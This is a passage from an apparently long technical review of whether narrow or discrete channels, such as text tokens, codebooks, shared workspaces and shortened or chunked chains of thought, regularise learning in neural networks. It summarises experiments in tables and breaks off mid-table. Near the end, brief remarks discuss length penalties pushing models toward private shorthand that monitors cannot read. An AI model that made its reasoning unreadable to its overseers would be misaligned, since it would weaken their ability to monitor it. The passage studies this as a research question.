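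Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, apply the same argument to reasoning. Writing a token discards any noise too small to change which token scores highest, while a hidden state fed back into the model keeps it. If each step multiplies existing errors by a factor K and adds fresh noise, the average squared error after T steps is

(1 − K^(2T)) / (1 − K²) × the squared noise of one step

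After 30 steps, the typical error is about 38 times the noise of one step if K = 1.1, but 2.3 times if K = 0.9. Further steps hardly increase the error in the second case. Zou and colleagues state this as an exact result, but the formula generally gives an upper limit, because K is the most that a step can stretch any difference. Models that feed back hidden states during pretraining can become unstable, but training with additional passes has kept some of them stable for long runs, so there are remedies other than rounding.

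Zou and colleagues use this argument to explain why Coconut did worse than text on school mathematics. Noise may explain part of the gap, but LOTUS almost closed it without rounding its vectors, so poor training probably explains more.

Rounding helps only if the noise stays small. If noise pushes the cable above 2.5 volts when it should carry 0, the repeater sends a perfect 5 volts, and every later repeater preserves the mistake. Similarly, a model that writes "86" instead of "68" starts its next step from the wrong number. *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) notes that in chain of thought, errors in a token can propagate once the model has generated it. If each of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being a serious mistake, only 37% of chains will have none. A model can still recover if it checks its work and notices the mistake.

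Tokens are also less well separated than the two voltages. When a model gives two tokens nearly equal scores, a tiny error can change which one scores higher. Models also often choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a model that gives "68" a probability of 0.9 will write something else a tenth of the time even without noise. The theorem from Zou and colleagues avoids this random choice by assuming that the model always writes the token with the highest score.

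Invented symbols could limit the build-up of errors just as words do. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) proposes Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR), which converts hidden states into codes from a fixed set, and claims that this reduces the build-up. If text helps only because it rounds hidden states to a fixed set of symbols, such codes should work just as well, and the reasoning would not need to be readable.

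### Breaking a problem into reusable parts

A narrow channel might also affect what a model learns to represent. Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, proposes that a learning system should repeatedly select a few elements from its large internal state and use them to make a prediction or a decision. He takes the idea from human attention, since people are aware of only a few things at a time. A few facts about a tower of blocks may be enough to predict whether it will fall, even though predicting exactly where every block will land is almost impossible. Training a system to make such predictions from few elements would push it to represent those facts separately.

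Bengio suggests that language could strengthen this effect. A sentence mentions only a few concepts, so having to express its thoughts in sentences could push a system to keep those concepts distinct.

*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) gives a reason to expect a narrow channel to help learning. With a rule like "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground", you can make a strong prediction from very few facts, whereas you can predict much less about one pixel of an image from three others. If much of the knowledge people use for reasoning consists of such short rules, a channel with room for only a few concepts loses little. Rules can also apply to many things, so someone who knows that hungry people look for food doesn't need to learn it again for John. A shared channel helps with this if different parts of a system use the same format.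 A warning of fire can then lead to the same response whether the system smelled the fire or saw it.

The counting argument shows how much reusable parts could help. Suppose a message names one of ten colours and one of ten shapes, and the receiver must accept or reject the object. There are 100 possible messages, so an unrestricted receiver could learn any of 2¹⁰⁰ rules. If it judges colour and shape separately and accepts only if both pass, there are at most 2²⁰ rules it could learn. With 10,000 examples, this lowers the bound from 0.060 to 0.029. If the receiver has learned about purple and about triangles from other objects, it can also judge a purple triangle correctly without having seen one.

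The channel has 100 messages in both cases, so the gain comes from how the receiver uses the parts. Narrowness alone doesn't ensure that the receiver will use them this way. A sender could give each of the 100 objects an arbitrary two-symbol code, which would fit the channel just as well but wouldn't help with new combinations. Goyal and Bengio acknowledge that knowledge can be divided into parts in a huge number of ways. Bengio also leaves open how to train the mechanism that selects the elements, because a system rewarded only for correct predictions could choose things that are trivial to predict.

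Compressing a thought into a sentence can also lose information. Bengio points out that a mental image is hard to put into words, and he expects the internal state to be richer than the sentence.

Large language models may gain less from a narrow channel than the small systems these ideas were meant for. Goyal and Bengio compare built-in assumptions to "training data in disguise" and expect even good ones to help less when a model has a very large dataset. Pretraining on human text also teaches a model how people divide the world into concepts, and the model may still benefit from those concepts when it reasons in hidden states.

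Reusable parts matter most for problems unlike those in training. The bounds above do not cover such problems, because they assume that new examples come from the same source as the training data. A model trained on additions of up to five digits could satisfy the bounds and still fail on six-digit additions.

### What an experiment has to show

An experiment can support the claim that a narrow channel regularises learning only if it compares the narrow channel with a wider one at equal training data and compute. The model with the narrow channel should do better on new problems without fitting the training problems any better. If it also fits the training problems better, the channel may have made the task easier to learn, which would be useful but would not be regularisation.

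| Narrow model's fit to the training data | Narrow model on new problems | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same or worse | Better | Regularisation |
| Better | Better | Easier training |
| Same | Same, with fewer tokens | Greater efficiency |
| Worse | Worse | Lost information or poor training |

Researchers should also tune the wide model separately, including its weight decay and noise. If it then performs as well as the narrow one, a narrow channel is one of several ways to get the same benefit.

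The experiment also has to confirm that the answer depends on the channel. In a transformer, the part that writes the answer can usually attend to the original question, so the word "eggs" is still available after the model has written "3 × 12 − 5". *CALR* (2026) tested this in a supervised version of DLR, which answered 53% of its test problems correctly with its own codes, 52% with random codes, and 51% with the codes deleted. The model was answering from the question rather than from its codes, so the codes can't have regularised its reasoning or protected it from errors.

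Swapping the channel's contents between problems is a better test than deleting them. *CALR* also examined a method that reasons in continuous vectors. Its accuracy fell from 43% to 1% when the vectors were removed, but it still scored 42% with vectors taken from a different problem. The model needed some vectors to work, but they contained almost nothing about the problem it was solving.

Testing the other two arguments requires different comparisons. If rounding prevents errors from building up, its advantage should grow with the number of steps, and a continuous model should benefit from rounding its vectors to a fixed set of values between steps. If a narrow channel produces reusable parts, its advantage should be largest on new combinations of familiar elements. Most of these comparisons are easier to run in small networks, where researchers can set the number of possible messages exactly.

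## Experiments on limited channels in smaller networks

Most of the experiments behind the regulariser argument date from 2017 to 2022, before models reasoned at length in text. Researchers restricted what one part of a small network, usually trained from scratch, could pass to another. Narrower channels often helped, but a channel could also be too narrow. Some of the benefit came from how the researchers trained the networks rather than from the restriction.

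### Rounding the messages between parts of a network

In 2021, Liu and colleagues tested a method that makes only the messages between parts of a network discrete. It divides each message into segments and rounds each segment to an entry in a learned codebook. They tried it on several kinds of network. In a transformer, they rounded the information that attention brings to a position from other positions, and only in the last two layers. The position's own hidden state stayed continuous.

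One test used pictures of coloured shapes, with questions about a single object or about relations between two or three objects. The table gives test accuracy.

| Messages in the transformer | One object | Two objects | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 97.8% | 76.0% | 57.3% |
| Discrete, 16 segments | 98.0% | 84.0% | 61.3% |
| Discrete, 8 segments | 98.8% | 88.0% | 62.7% |
| Discrete, 1 segment | 98.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |

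Questions about two objects improved most. Each extra segment widens the channel, and the middle width tested scored best. Results with one segment varied by about 7.5 points either way, so its lower score may be partly due to chance. Test accuracy alone can't show whether the discrete messages reduced overfitting or made the task easier to learn.

Other tests used situations unlike those in training, where the gains should be largest if the argument about reusable parts is right. Liu and colleagues trained a graph network, which passes messages between objects, to predict how five objects would move on a grid. When tested with only two or three objects, the version with discrete messages predicted better than the version with continuous messages.

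The same kind of network also predicted movement in eight Atari games, starting from different frames than in training. Discrete messages raised the score in all eight. Liu and colleagues count six of the gains as statistically significant, but only five have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. The score for Pong rose from 0.14 to 0.30, while the gain in Boxing, from 0.92 to 0.95, could easily be chance (p = 0.69).

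How much rounding helped also depended on which values were rounded. The graph network adds up the messages that reach each object, and rounding the total worked well. Rounding each message before adding them gave significantly worse results, which also varied a lot from run to run. In a recurrent network that had to add up a list of numbers, rounding the inputs or the updates to its state helped a little, but much less than rounding the messages between its modules.

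Liu and colleagues chose tasks in which parts of the network must communicate and discrete symbols can describe what they communicate. Their results show that a discrete channel can help when it suits the problem, but not how common such problems are. They acknowledge that rounding can also limit what a network can compute.

### Letting the network choose the width

A year later, Liu and colleagues tested their adaptive version, in which the network picks a codebook for each message. Training penalised larger codebooks to discourage unnecessary use of wide channels. The version in this table rounds each message in stages, from fine to coarse, then picks one stage. Higher scores are better.

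| Prediction task | Continuous | Fixed codebook | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.130 | 0.152 | 0.177 |
| BankHeist | 0.397 | 0.371 | 0.414 |
| Berzerk | 0.436 | 0.584 | 0.580 |
| Boxing | 0.873 | 0.908 | 0.957 |
| MsPacman | 0.152 | 0.135 | 0.057 |
| Pong | 0.169 | 0.201 | 0.225 |
| Shapes on a grid | 0.674 | 0.672 | 0.692 |
| SpaceInvaders | 0.138 | 0.199 | 0.232 |

The fixed codebook beat continuous messages on five of the eight tasks, and the adaptive codebook beat them on seven. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. An exception is MsPacman, where the adaptive codebook lost more than half of the original score.

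In the 2021 experiments, discrete messages raised scores in both BankHeist and MsPacman, whereas here a fixed codebook slightly lowered them. The results are not directly comparable, because the continuous network scored 0.82 on BankHeist in the earlier experiments and 0.40 in these. But the reversal suggests that the benefit depends on details of the setup.

Liu and colleagues also found that adding a continuous option to the set of codebooks improved performance on some tasks. So rounding had been discarding useful information from at least some messages.

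They then tested groups of cooperating agents that send each other messages about what they see. In one game, three agents had to spread out to cover three landmarks without colliding, and the adaptive channel did better than a fixed one. However, the fixed channel sent one code from a codebook of 16, or 4 bits per message, while every adaptive option allowed at least 4 bits and the widest allowed 32 (four codes from a codebook of 256). Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra capacity.

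Harder prediction tasks tended to end up with narrower channels. Liu and colleagues suggest that these tasks may need stronger regularisation, or that training may have settled on a width that was too small.

### A workspace with a few slots

A channel can also be narrow because it has little space, even if its contents are continuous. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) used such a channel in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*. They borrowed from a neuroscience theory in which specialised parts of the brain share information through a common workspace.

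Modules in a network (or positions, in a transformer) normally exchange information in pairs. The workspace replaces these exchanges with a few shared slots. At each step, attention determines which modules write to the slots and how much, and then every module reads from them. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of modules, rather than with its square as in pairwise exchange.

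The most informative experiment varied the number of slots in a network that predicts the paths of bouncing balls. The separation score measures how well the network represents the balls separately in its internal state, and a perfect score is 1.

| Workspace | Separation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| None (pairwise exchange) | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
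| 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

Goyal and colleagues interpret the drop in performance at ten slots as evidence that limiting bandwidth helps. The result at two slots is equally important, because that network did worse than one with no workspace. Eight slots worked almost as well as five, yet ten were hardly better than none. This pattern is odd, so the exact best number may not mean much outside this task.

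The benefits were smaller on a more realistic task, finding where an object ended up in a video after other objects had moved around and sometimes covered it. An ordinary transformer ranked the right location first 70.8% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the better of the two workspace versions. The reported variation was 0.3 to 0.4 points for each, so the results were close to a tie.

A workspace seemed to help more when a network learned one Atari game and then another. Across 36 pairs of games, adding the workspace raised the median score by 13% on the first game and 11% on the second. The researchers attribute this to a better division of knowledge between modules, so that learning the second game interferes less with the first.

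Most of these comparisons change more than the width of the channel. The workspace keeps memory from one step to the next, and a slot can combine information from several modules. Either feature could improve performance even if the channel were not limited. The bouncing-ball experiment avoids this problem because every version with slots has both features.

### One symbol between two networks

Signalling games are a close experimental counterpart to the simple model with a sender and a receiver. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2020) trained two networks together, one of which could send the other a single symbol from a vocabulary of 1,024. The symbols had no preassigned meanings.

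In the first game, the sender sees a number between 0 and 255, written as eight bits. The receiver sees some of those bits and has to output all eight. If three bits are missing, the sender could send the whole number or only those three. Kharitonov and colleagues measured the entropy of the messages, which is the average information they carry. The entropy stayed close to the number of missing bits, even when training included a term that encouraged more varied messages.

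The exception was a version in which the receiver already saw the whole number. The messages then carried a good deal of unnecessary information, but shuffling them between problems barely changed the receiver's accuracy, so the receiver had not been using them.

In a second game, the receiver had to sort pictures of two handwritten digits into between 2 and 100 groups. The messages again carried little more information than the answer required. The sender had apparently learned to classify the picture and send the receiver the result.

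Ordinary training can't adjust the sender through a discrete symbol, so the researchers let the sender send a blend of symbols while training on the picture game. They added random noise to the sender's score for each symbol and used the noisy scores to make the blend. The lower a setting called the temperature, the closer the blend is to a single symbol. After training, the sender always sends only its highest-scoring symbol, whatever the temperature was.

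To test for overfitting, Kharitonov and colleagues used ten groups and shuffled the correct answers in the training data, so networks could do well only by memorising. Two control networks had no noisy channel. One connected sender and receiver directly, and the other passed on a blend of symbols. Both memorised nearly all the shuffled answers within 150 passes through the data. After 200 passes, the network trained at a temperature of 10 reached 80% accuracy, while the one trained at a temperature of 1 was well below 20%, not far above guessing.

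A further run shuffled only half of the answers. Every network first learned the real pattern and classified about 97% of new pictures correctly. The controls and the high-temperature network then began memorising the false answers, and their accuracy on new pictures fell, while the low-temperature network's accuracy stayed high. This is direct evidence of regularisation, because the low-temperature network fitted the training data less well than the others but did better on new data.

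The size of the vocabulary doesn't explain the difference. Both noisy networks had the same 1,024 symbols, and sending a memorised answer, which is one of ten groups, takes only about 3.3 bits. The control that sent blends without noise behaved like the direct connection, and Kharitonov and colleagues conclude that the noise during training was essential. They think the two networks have to coordinate to memorise, and that noise makes it hard to pass along the information this requires.

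They checked this by adding an extra layer just before or just after the channel. At the low temperature, a layer before the channel helped the networks memorise much more than a layer after it. The sender can therefore still memorise on its own, as the theory in the previous section allows. The noise may also only slow memorising, since the low-temperature network had started to improve on the shuffled answers after 150 passes.

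The experiment also supports the argument that rounding removes small errors. Networks trained at a temperature of 0.1 were the hardest to fool with pictures altered slightly to cause mistakes. They were just as robust when the researchers removed the noise before the attack, which suggests that well-separated symbols protected them.

Training these networks was unreliable. In the number game, two of the training methods succeeded in more than half of the runs, and a third method succeeded in only about 20%. Kharitonov and colleagues analysed only the successful runs, so their results show what discrete communication looks like when it works but not how well a developer could expect it to work.

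Short messages are not necessarily meaningful to people either. Kharitonov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bouchacourt and Baroni in which networks had to tell apart pictures from about 500 categories, such as cats and dogs. The networks developed symbols for low-level properties of the pictures instead of the categories, perhaps because naming one of 500 categories takes about 9 bits and a cruder comparison needs only a few.

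### Learning through a written description

Messages that must be in ordinary language can bring human concepts with them. "Left of the circle" is easier to express than the average colour of a few particular pixels, and it is more likely to be a useful concept. *Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) used this idea to help networks learn from a handful of examples.

In the image task, the model sees four pictures that share a concept, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and must judge whether a fifth picture fits it. Each of the 9,000 training problems comes with a written description. One network learns to judge whether a picture matches a description, and a second learns to propose descriptions from examples. New problems have no description, so the second network proposes several. The model keeps the one that best fits the four pictures and uses it to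 judge the fifth.

The description is a bottleneck because the final judgement uses only the description and the new picture. If the description leaves something out, the model can't recover it from the four examples.

Andreas and colleagues compared this model with two others. One learned from the same pictures without language. The other also learned to predict the descriptions during training but didn't use them afterwards.

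| Task | No language | Language in training only | Description as bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared concept in pictures (guessing gives 50%) | 64% | 64% | 70% |
| String editing | 62% | 59% | 76% |

In the string-editing task, the model sees five words changed according to a hidden rule and has to apply the rule to a sixth. The descriptions came from people guessing the rule. Using a description as a bottleneck helped much more here than it did with pictures.

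The descriptions of the pictures rarely matched the true concept, even when the answer was right. Sometimes a partial description was enough, for example when only one of the pictures contained a circle. When the researchers supplied the correct description, accuracy rose from 70% to 78%, so errors in the descriptions had reduced accuracy substantially.

These numbers seem to favour a readable channel over both alternatives, but only the bottleneck model tests several descriptions against the examples before it answers. The model that used language only in training also turned out to be a weak control.

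### Language as a training signal

Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, separated the effects of learning to describe pictures and having to rely on the description. They point out that the earlier control used separate networks for the examples and the new picture, and that only the network for the examples learned to predict language. In their version, one network processes both and learns representations from which a second network can write the description. They discard the second network after training.

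They repeated the picture task with three different image networks and added a harder task with photographs of birds. In the bird task, the model sees one photograph from each of five unfamiliar species and has to match a new photograph to one of those species.

| Test | No language | Description as bottleneck | Language in training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, pretrained image network | 60.6% | 66.6% | 67.3% |
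| Shapes, 4-layer network from scratch | 50.9% | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| Shapes, 18-layer network from scratch | 58.7% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| Birds | 58.0% | 54.0% | 61.2% |

Using language only in training did at least as well as the bottleneck every time. On shapes, the difference was within the margin of error. On birds, the bottleneck model did more than 7 points worse, and it also did worse than the model with no language. Mu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck model's advantage over a model without language probably came from what it learned by predicting descriptions, and that having to use the descriptions could hurt.

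The bottleneck model also used the available text less efficiently. When language was used only in training, a few captions for each species were enough to help, and going beyond 20 added little. The bottleneck model needed far more captions just to approach the score of the model without language. It also had to write descriptions before answering, which made it up to 50 times slower.

The bottleneck model's descriptions of birds often read well but got details wrong, such as the colour of the beak, which is unsurprising given that it learned to write from about 2,000 captions. A language model pretrained on much of the internet would describe birds far better, and the bottleneck might reduce its performance less or not at all.

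Mu and colleagues limit their conclusion to visual tasks like theirs. They did not repeat the string-editing test, where the bottleneck's advantage had been largest. A written rule such as "replace the last vowel with e" can contain everything the model needs, whereas a short description of a photograph always leaves something out. A text bottleneck may therefore work better for problems that people can state fully in words, which would include much of mathematics and programming.

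LOTUS, the latent method that learns to predict written solutions but reasons in vectors, uses language similarly at a much larger scale. Its largest version was nearly as accurate as text reasoning on school mathematics. This is consistent with Mu and colleagues' view that much of the value of language lies in training, but it is not evidence that removing the text improves accuracy.

Concept bottleneck models use a list of named features instead of a sentence. To identify a bird, for example, the network first predicts features such as wing colour and beak shape, then predicts the species from those features alone. A person can check the predicted features and correct mistakes before the network gives its answer. But the network couldn't distinguish two species that differ only in a feature missing from the list. Mu and colleagues expect that learning to predict features would bring gains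 similar to those from language. A fair test of a concept bottleneck would therefore include a network that learns to predict the same features but doesn't have to rely on them to identify the species.

### New combinations of familiar words

SCAN is a standard test of whether a model has learned reusable parts. The model must translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. During training it sees "jump" only as a command on its own, and it is then tested on commands such as "jump twice".

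*Inducing Systematicity in Transformers by Attending to Structurally Quantized Embeddings* (Jiang, Zhou and Bansal, 2024) gave a small transformer a discrete code for each word's grammatical role. If "walk" and "jump" share a code, attention treats them identically in the first layer, so the model can apply what it learned about "walk twice" to "jump twice". These codes are a narrow channel that determines only where attention goes, and the words still pass through in full.

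They compared this strict design with a softer one, in which attention uses the full words and training only penalises the model when its results differ from those it would get with the codes. The second column gives results on CoGnition, a set of English sentences that combine familiar phrases in new ways, to be translated into Chinese. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100.

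| Model | SCAN accuracy | CoGnition, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 40.0% | 60.5 |
| Codes learned but not used in attention | 53.8% | 61.1 |
| Attention must use the codes | 99.4% | 59.9 |
| Training encourages attention to follow the codes | 47.4% | 62.4 |

The strict channel almost solved SCAN but made translation worse. In ordinary language, words with the same grammatical role can lead to different readings. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy. Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. A model that gives both adjectives the same code has to direct its attention the same way in both sentences, so it can't use the adjective to work out what "it" means.

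The strict design worked on SCAN only with a suitable number of codes. With 6 codes, "jump" shared a code with the other verbs. With 12, "jump" had its own code, and nothing connected it to "walk".

More varied data also solved the problem, so the narrow channel had been making up for a shortage of examples. The version of SCAN in the table already had twice as many verbs as the original. With 20 times as many, an ordinary transformer got every command right, and its attention followed almost the same pattern whichever verb it was given.

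However, Jiang and colleagues found that the softer design still helped when examples were plentiful, improving scores on standard translation between English and French or German by 0.7 to 1.4 BLEU. As with the birds, a constraint that shaped training did better on natural data than one the model had to obey during use.

### Applying the results to reasoning models

The SCAN result probably matters less for a pretrained language model, because its training data contains "jump", "walk" and most other common words in a huge variety of sentences. A narrow channel could still help when developers train such a model on a small set of specialised problems.

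The channels in most of these experiments were also far smaller than a chain of thought. The signalling games allowed at most 10 bits per problem, less than a single token can carry. The games with cooperating agents allowed at most 32 bits per message, slightly less than two tokens can carry. The written descriptions were closest in size to real reasoning, and when Mu and colleagues compared the two methods fairly, using descriptions as a bottleneck worked no better than using language during training.

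A reasoning model can also usually look back at the question, whereas the model in the picture task with descriptions could not look back at its examples. Preventing a reasoning model from rereading the question would make its chain of thought a stricter bottleneck, but the model would then be unable to recover anything the text left out.

The finding about noise may apply more readily to larger models. During reinforcement learning, a model samples its tokens at random, which disturbs its reasoning much as noise disturbed the messages in the signalling game. If this disturbance is what discourages memorising, adding random noise to the vectors during training could give the same protection to a model that reasons in vectors. Wang and colleagues found that noise slightly improved prediction in their feedback model, but better prediction is not the same as resisting false answers. Repeating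 the shuffled-answer test on a pretrained model, once with text and once with noisy vectors, would show whether discrete tokens add any protection beyond that of the noise.

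## Shorter reasoning and smaller text memories

Developers can narrow the channel in a model that already reasons in text by making it write less, or by letting it write at length but read back only the most recent part. Both approaches save compute, so they would be useful even if they didn't improve learning. The regulariser argument holds only if the restricted model does better on new problems without fitting its training problems any better.

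### Length penalties and token budgets

During reinforcement learning, a length penalty lowers the reward for every token of reasoning:

reward = correctness − λ × number of tokens

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and 0.1 is deducted for every 1,000 tokens. A correct solution of 2,000 tokens scores 0.8 and one of 6,000 scores 0.4, so training favours the shorter one. On a hard problem, the same penalty can favour a wrong guess over a correct solution. A correct solution that needs 12,000 tokens scores −0.2, while a wrong guess after 1,000 tokens scores −0.1. Developers can avoid this with a smaller penalty, or by allowing more tokens for harder problems.

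In *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025), a model scores 1 point if it answers correctly within its token budget and 0 if it answers incorrectly or runs out of tokens.

Length penalties seem to hurt performance most on hard problems. In Anwar and colleagues' study, the version of GPT-OSS-120B trained to reason briefly lost far more accuracy on AIME than on MMLU-Pro, and its reasoning became less legible.

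Training a model to write less can still raise its score on easier problems. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained copies of the open model Qwen3-8B in several ways, with its built-in long-reasoning mode switched off. The table shows accuracy, with average token counts in brackets.

| Training | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% (1,205) | 44.9% (767) | 23.3% (3,981) |
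| Final responses only | 85.8% (394) | 39.4% (499) | 18.9% (2,745) |
| Reasoning and responses | 89.8% (1,522) | 45.5% (1,106) | 23.3% (4,627) |
| Reasoning and responses, then reinforcement learning | 92.6% (1,671) | 51.5% (1,382) | 25.6% (9,343) |

Training a model on final responses alone cut the text it wrote on MATH-500 by two thirds and raised its accuracy by 3.4 points. On the two harder tests, it wrote about a third less and its accuracy fell by 4 to 6 points. A model trained on full reasoning was more accurate on all three tests, so the first model's gain on MATH-500 probably came from the training and not from writing less.

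Ramji and colleagues also took the model in the last row and cut off its reasoning after a fixed number of tokens. HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one source, and the F1 score measures how much the answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Reasoning kept | MATH-500 | HotpotQA (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92.6% | 58.1 |
| 64 tokens | 84.8% | 53.1 |
| 48 tokens | 84.0% | 52.8 |
| 32 tokens | 80.9% | 51.0 |

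Cutting nearly all of the model's reasoning lowered its MATH-500 score by only about 12 points. Most of the removed text may still have been useful, because the response that followed was unrestricted and the model could do some of the missing work there. On the other hand, a model trained with a 32-token budget would probably use those tokens better than one whose reasoning is cut off mid-sentence.

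### Charging for surprise instead of length

*Reasoning as Compression* (2026) argues that uniform penalties and hard limits on length treat essential reasoning and redundant text alike. It uses the information bottleneck to define the ideal chain of thought as the least information about the question that is enough to predict the answer. It uses a conditional version of the bottleneck, which assumes the reader already has the question, so the chain only has to supply information that is not readily available from the question.

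To put this into practice, the method charges for each token according to how much information it carries by the standards of a frozen base model. In bits, the cost of a chain is

cost = sum of log₂(1 / q) over its tokens

Here q is the base model's probability for each token. A token with a probability of 0.98 counts as 0.03 bits, and one with a probability of 1/64 counts as 6 bits. If q were the same for every token in a vocabulary of 200,000, each would count as 17.6 bits, and the formula would be an ordinary length penalty.

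A length penalty counts the useful but predictable "68" in the earlier multiplication example as much as any other token. The new penalty barely counts it because it is predictable. Unfortunately, it also barely counts predictable padding, such as a third announcement that the model will check its work.

The two penalties may also affect legibility differently. A length penalty rewards a model for packing more into each token, which could lead to private shorthand. A penalty based on surprise removes much of that reward, because it penalizes shorthand more heavily when the base model assigns it a low probability. *Reasoning as Compression* reports that its method shortens reasoning with a Pareto-optimal trade-off, meaning that no alternative it compared was better on both accuracy and length. That would mean less wasted text, but it would not show that the model had learned anything more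 general.

### Reasoning in chunks

The Markovian Thinker limits what a model can reread but not how much it writes. Its training method, Delethink, deletes most of the earlier text at regular intervals. This makes the reasoning Markovian, meaning that each step depends only on the present state.

In the main experiment, the model first writes up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning. If it hasn't finished, the software starts a new context containing only the question, the first 100 tokens of the reasoning (which may include a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens. The model then writes up to 4,000 more tokens before the software trims the context again. Five rounds of writing allow 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens of reasoning.

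The software also clears the KV cache and recomputes it from the text it kept. Hidden states don't carry over from one chunk to the next, so anything the model will need later has to be in the kept text. Reinforcement learning rewards every chunk of a solution that ends in a correct answer, so the model can learn to write useful results near the end of a chunk.

Clearing old text makes attention cheaper. In an ordinary context, each new token attends to all the tokens before it, so a chain of N tokens takes about N²/2 comparisons for each attention head in each layer. With chunks of C tokens that each start with m carried over, the cost is

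K × C² / 2, where K = 1 + (N − C) / (C − m)

Reasoning over 24,000 tokens in one context takes 24,000² / 2, or 288 million, comparisons. Five chunks of 8,000 tokens take 32 million each, or 160 million in total. The saving grows quickly as the reasoning gets longer.

| Tokens of reasoning | One context | Chunks of 8,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 288 million | 160 million | 1.8 |
| 96,000 | 4.6 billion | 0.74 billion | 6.3 |
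| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 8.0 billion | 63 |

Chunking adds to the model's operations other than attention, because the model processes the carried-over tokens twice. The five chunks put 40,000 tokens through these operations instead of 24,000. Aghajohari and colleagues say this extra work can outweigh the saving in attention when the reasoning is shorter than about 32,000 tokens. At a million tokens, they calculate that chunks reduce the total arithmetic by a factor of 17, compared with 63 for attention alone.

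Chunks also save memory. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model in these experiments, the KV cache for a single million-token chain would fill an H100 chip. With a fixed chunk size, the cache stops growing, and each chip can work on more solutions at once. In training runs with a 24,000-token limit, a chip generated 8,500 tokens per second with chunks and 6,000 without. A full training step took 215 seconds instead of 248.5, even though updating the weights took 10 seconds longer. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training on chains that average 96,000 tokens would take 7 months on one H100 with chunks and 27 months without.

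### What the smaller memory did to accuracy

Aghajohari and colleagues trained a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, once with its reasoning split into chunks and once without. With the same 24,000-token limit, the chunked model scored higher on three sets of competition problems. It matched or slightly beat the ordinary model on GPQA Diamond and a programming test, neither of which resembled the training problems. The researchers tuned the training settings for ordinary reasoning and reused them for Delethink, their chunked method, so the comparison did not favour it.

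The total amount of reasoning still mattered. A model trained with ordinary reasoning and a limit of 8,000 tokens scored 5.5% lower than the chunked model. Both models read at most about 8,000 tokens at a time, but the chunked model could write three times as many in total, so a long chain of thought was useful even when the model could not reread most of it.

Other tests suggest that the advantage over ordinary long reasoning doesn't come from regularisation. Aghajohari and colleagues also trained models with chunks of 4,000 and 2,000 tokens, which carry over 2,000 and 1,000 tokens respectively, and kept the total near 24,000. If a smaller memory prevented overfitting, these models should have done better on new problems for the same reward in training. Chunks of 4,000 did about as well as chunks of 8,000 on both measures, and chunks of 2,000 did worse on both, probably because the model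 lost information it needed.

Aghajohari and colleagues offer a different explanation, that models may think better in short contexts because most pretraining uses them. This would also help explain what happened when they let the models write beyond the limit used in training. The ordinary model stopped improving at about 24,000 tokens, while the chunked one continued to improve up to 128,000. The chunked model never had to read more than about 8,000 tokens at once, however long its solution, whereas the ordinary model had to handle contexts longer than any it had trained on. The chunked model's better generalisation to longer reasoning was therefore not necessarily due to its narrower channel.

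The researchers then trained the chunked model for another 150 steps on harder problems, with a limit of 96,000 tokens. It solved 49% of AIME 2024, and its solutions averaged 36,000 tokens.

Larger models can reason in chunks without special training. GPT-OSS-120B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model kept nearly all of their accuracy with chunks of 16,000 tokens. GPT-OSS-120B's most frequent answer was correct on 161 GPQA Diamond questions with chunks and 159 without. Both models were less accurate with chunks of 8,000 tokens than with ordinary reasoning.

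Crosswords were a harder test because a solver has to remember every word already in the grid. The two models did about as well with chunks as without on 7-by-7 puzzles, but worse with chunks on 14-by-14 puzzles. Some problems have too many partial results to fit into a few thousand tokens, at least for a model that doesn't know its older text is about to disappear.

The model needed the deleted text to reach its later conclusions. These experiments mostly show that a model can reason at length without rereading everything it has written.

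The effect on legibility is unknown. A monitor could benefit, because the text kept at each boundary contains everything that can influence the rest of the solution. But Aghajohari and colleagues speculate that a model with limited space may learn to use tokens that stand for broader ideas. That could make the text more abstract, or turn it into shorthand that only the model understands. They did not test for either.

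### Answering without seeing the question

Delethink shows the model the question again in every chunk. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) removes the question after the model has written a short chain of thought. The model must then predict the answer from that text alone, which makes the chain of thought a strict bottleneck.

The reward compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original:

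reward = ln p(answer | trained model's reasoning) − ln p₀(answer | original model's reasoning)

If the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 after reading its own reasoning, and the original model gives it 0.15 after reading its own reasoning, the reward is ln(0.6 / 0.15), or about 1.39. The trained model is also penalized for moving away from the original's way of writing, which discourages hidden codes.

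Viteri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, with 50 to 150 tokens of reasoning depending on the task. They also trained a version that could still see the question when it answered.

| Task | Before training | Question visible | Question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
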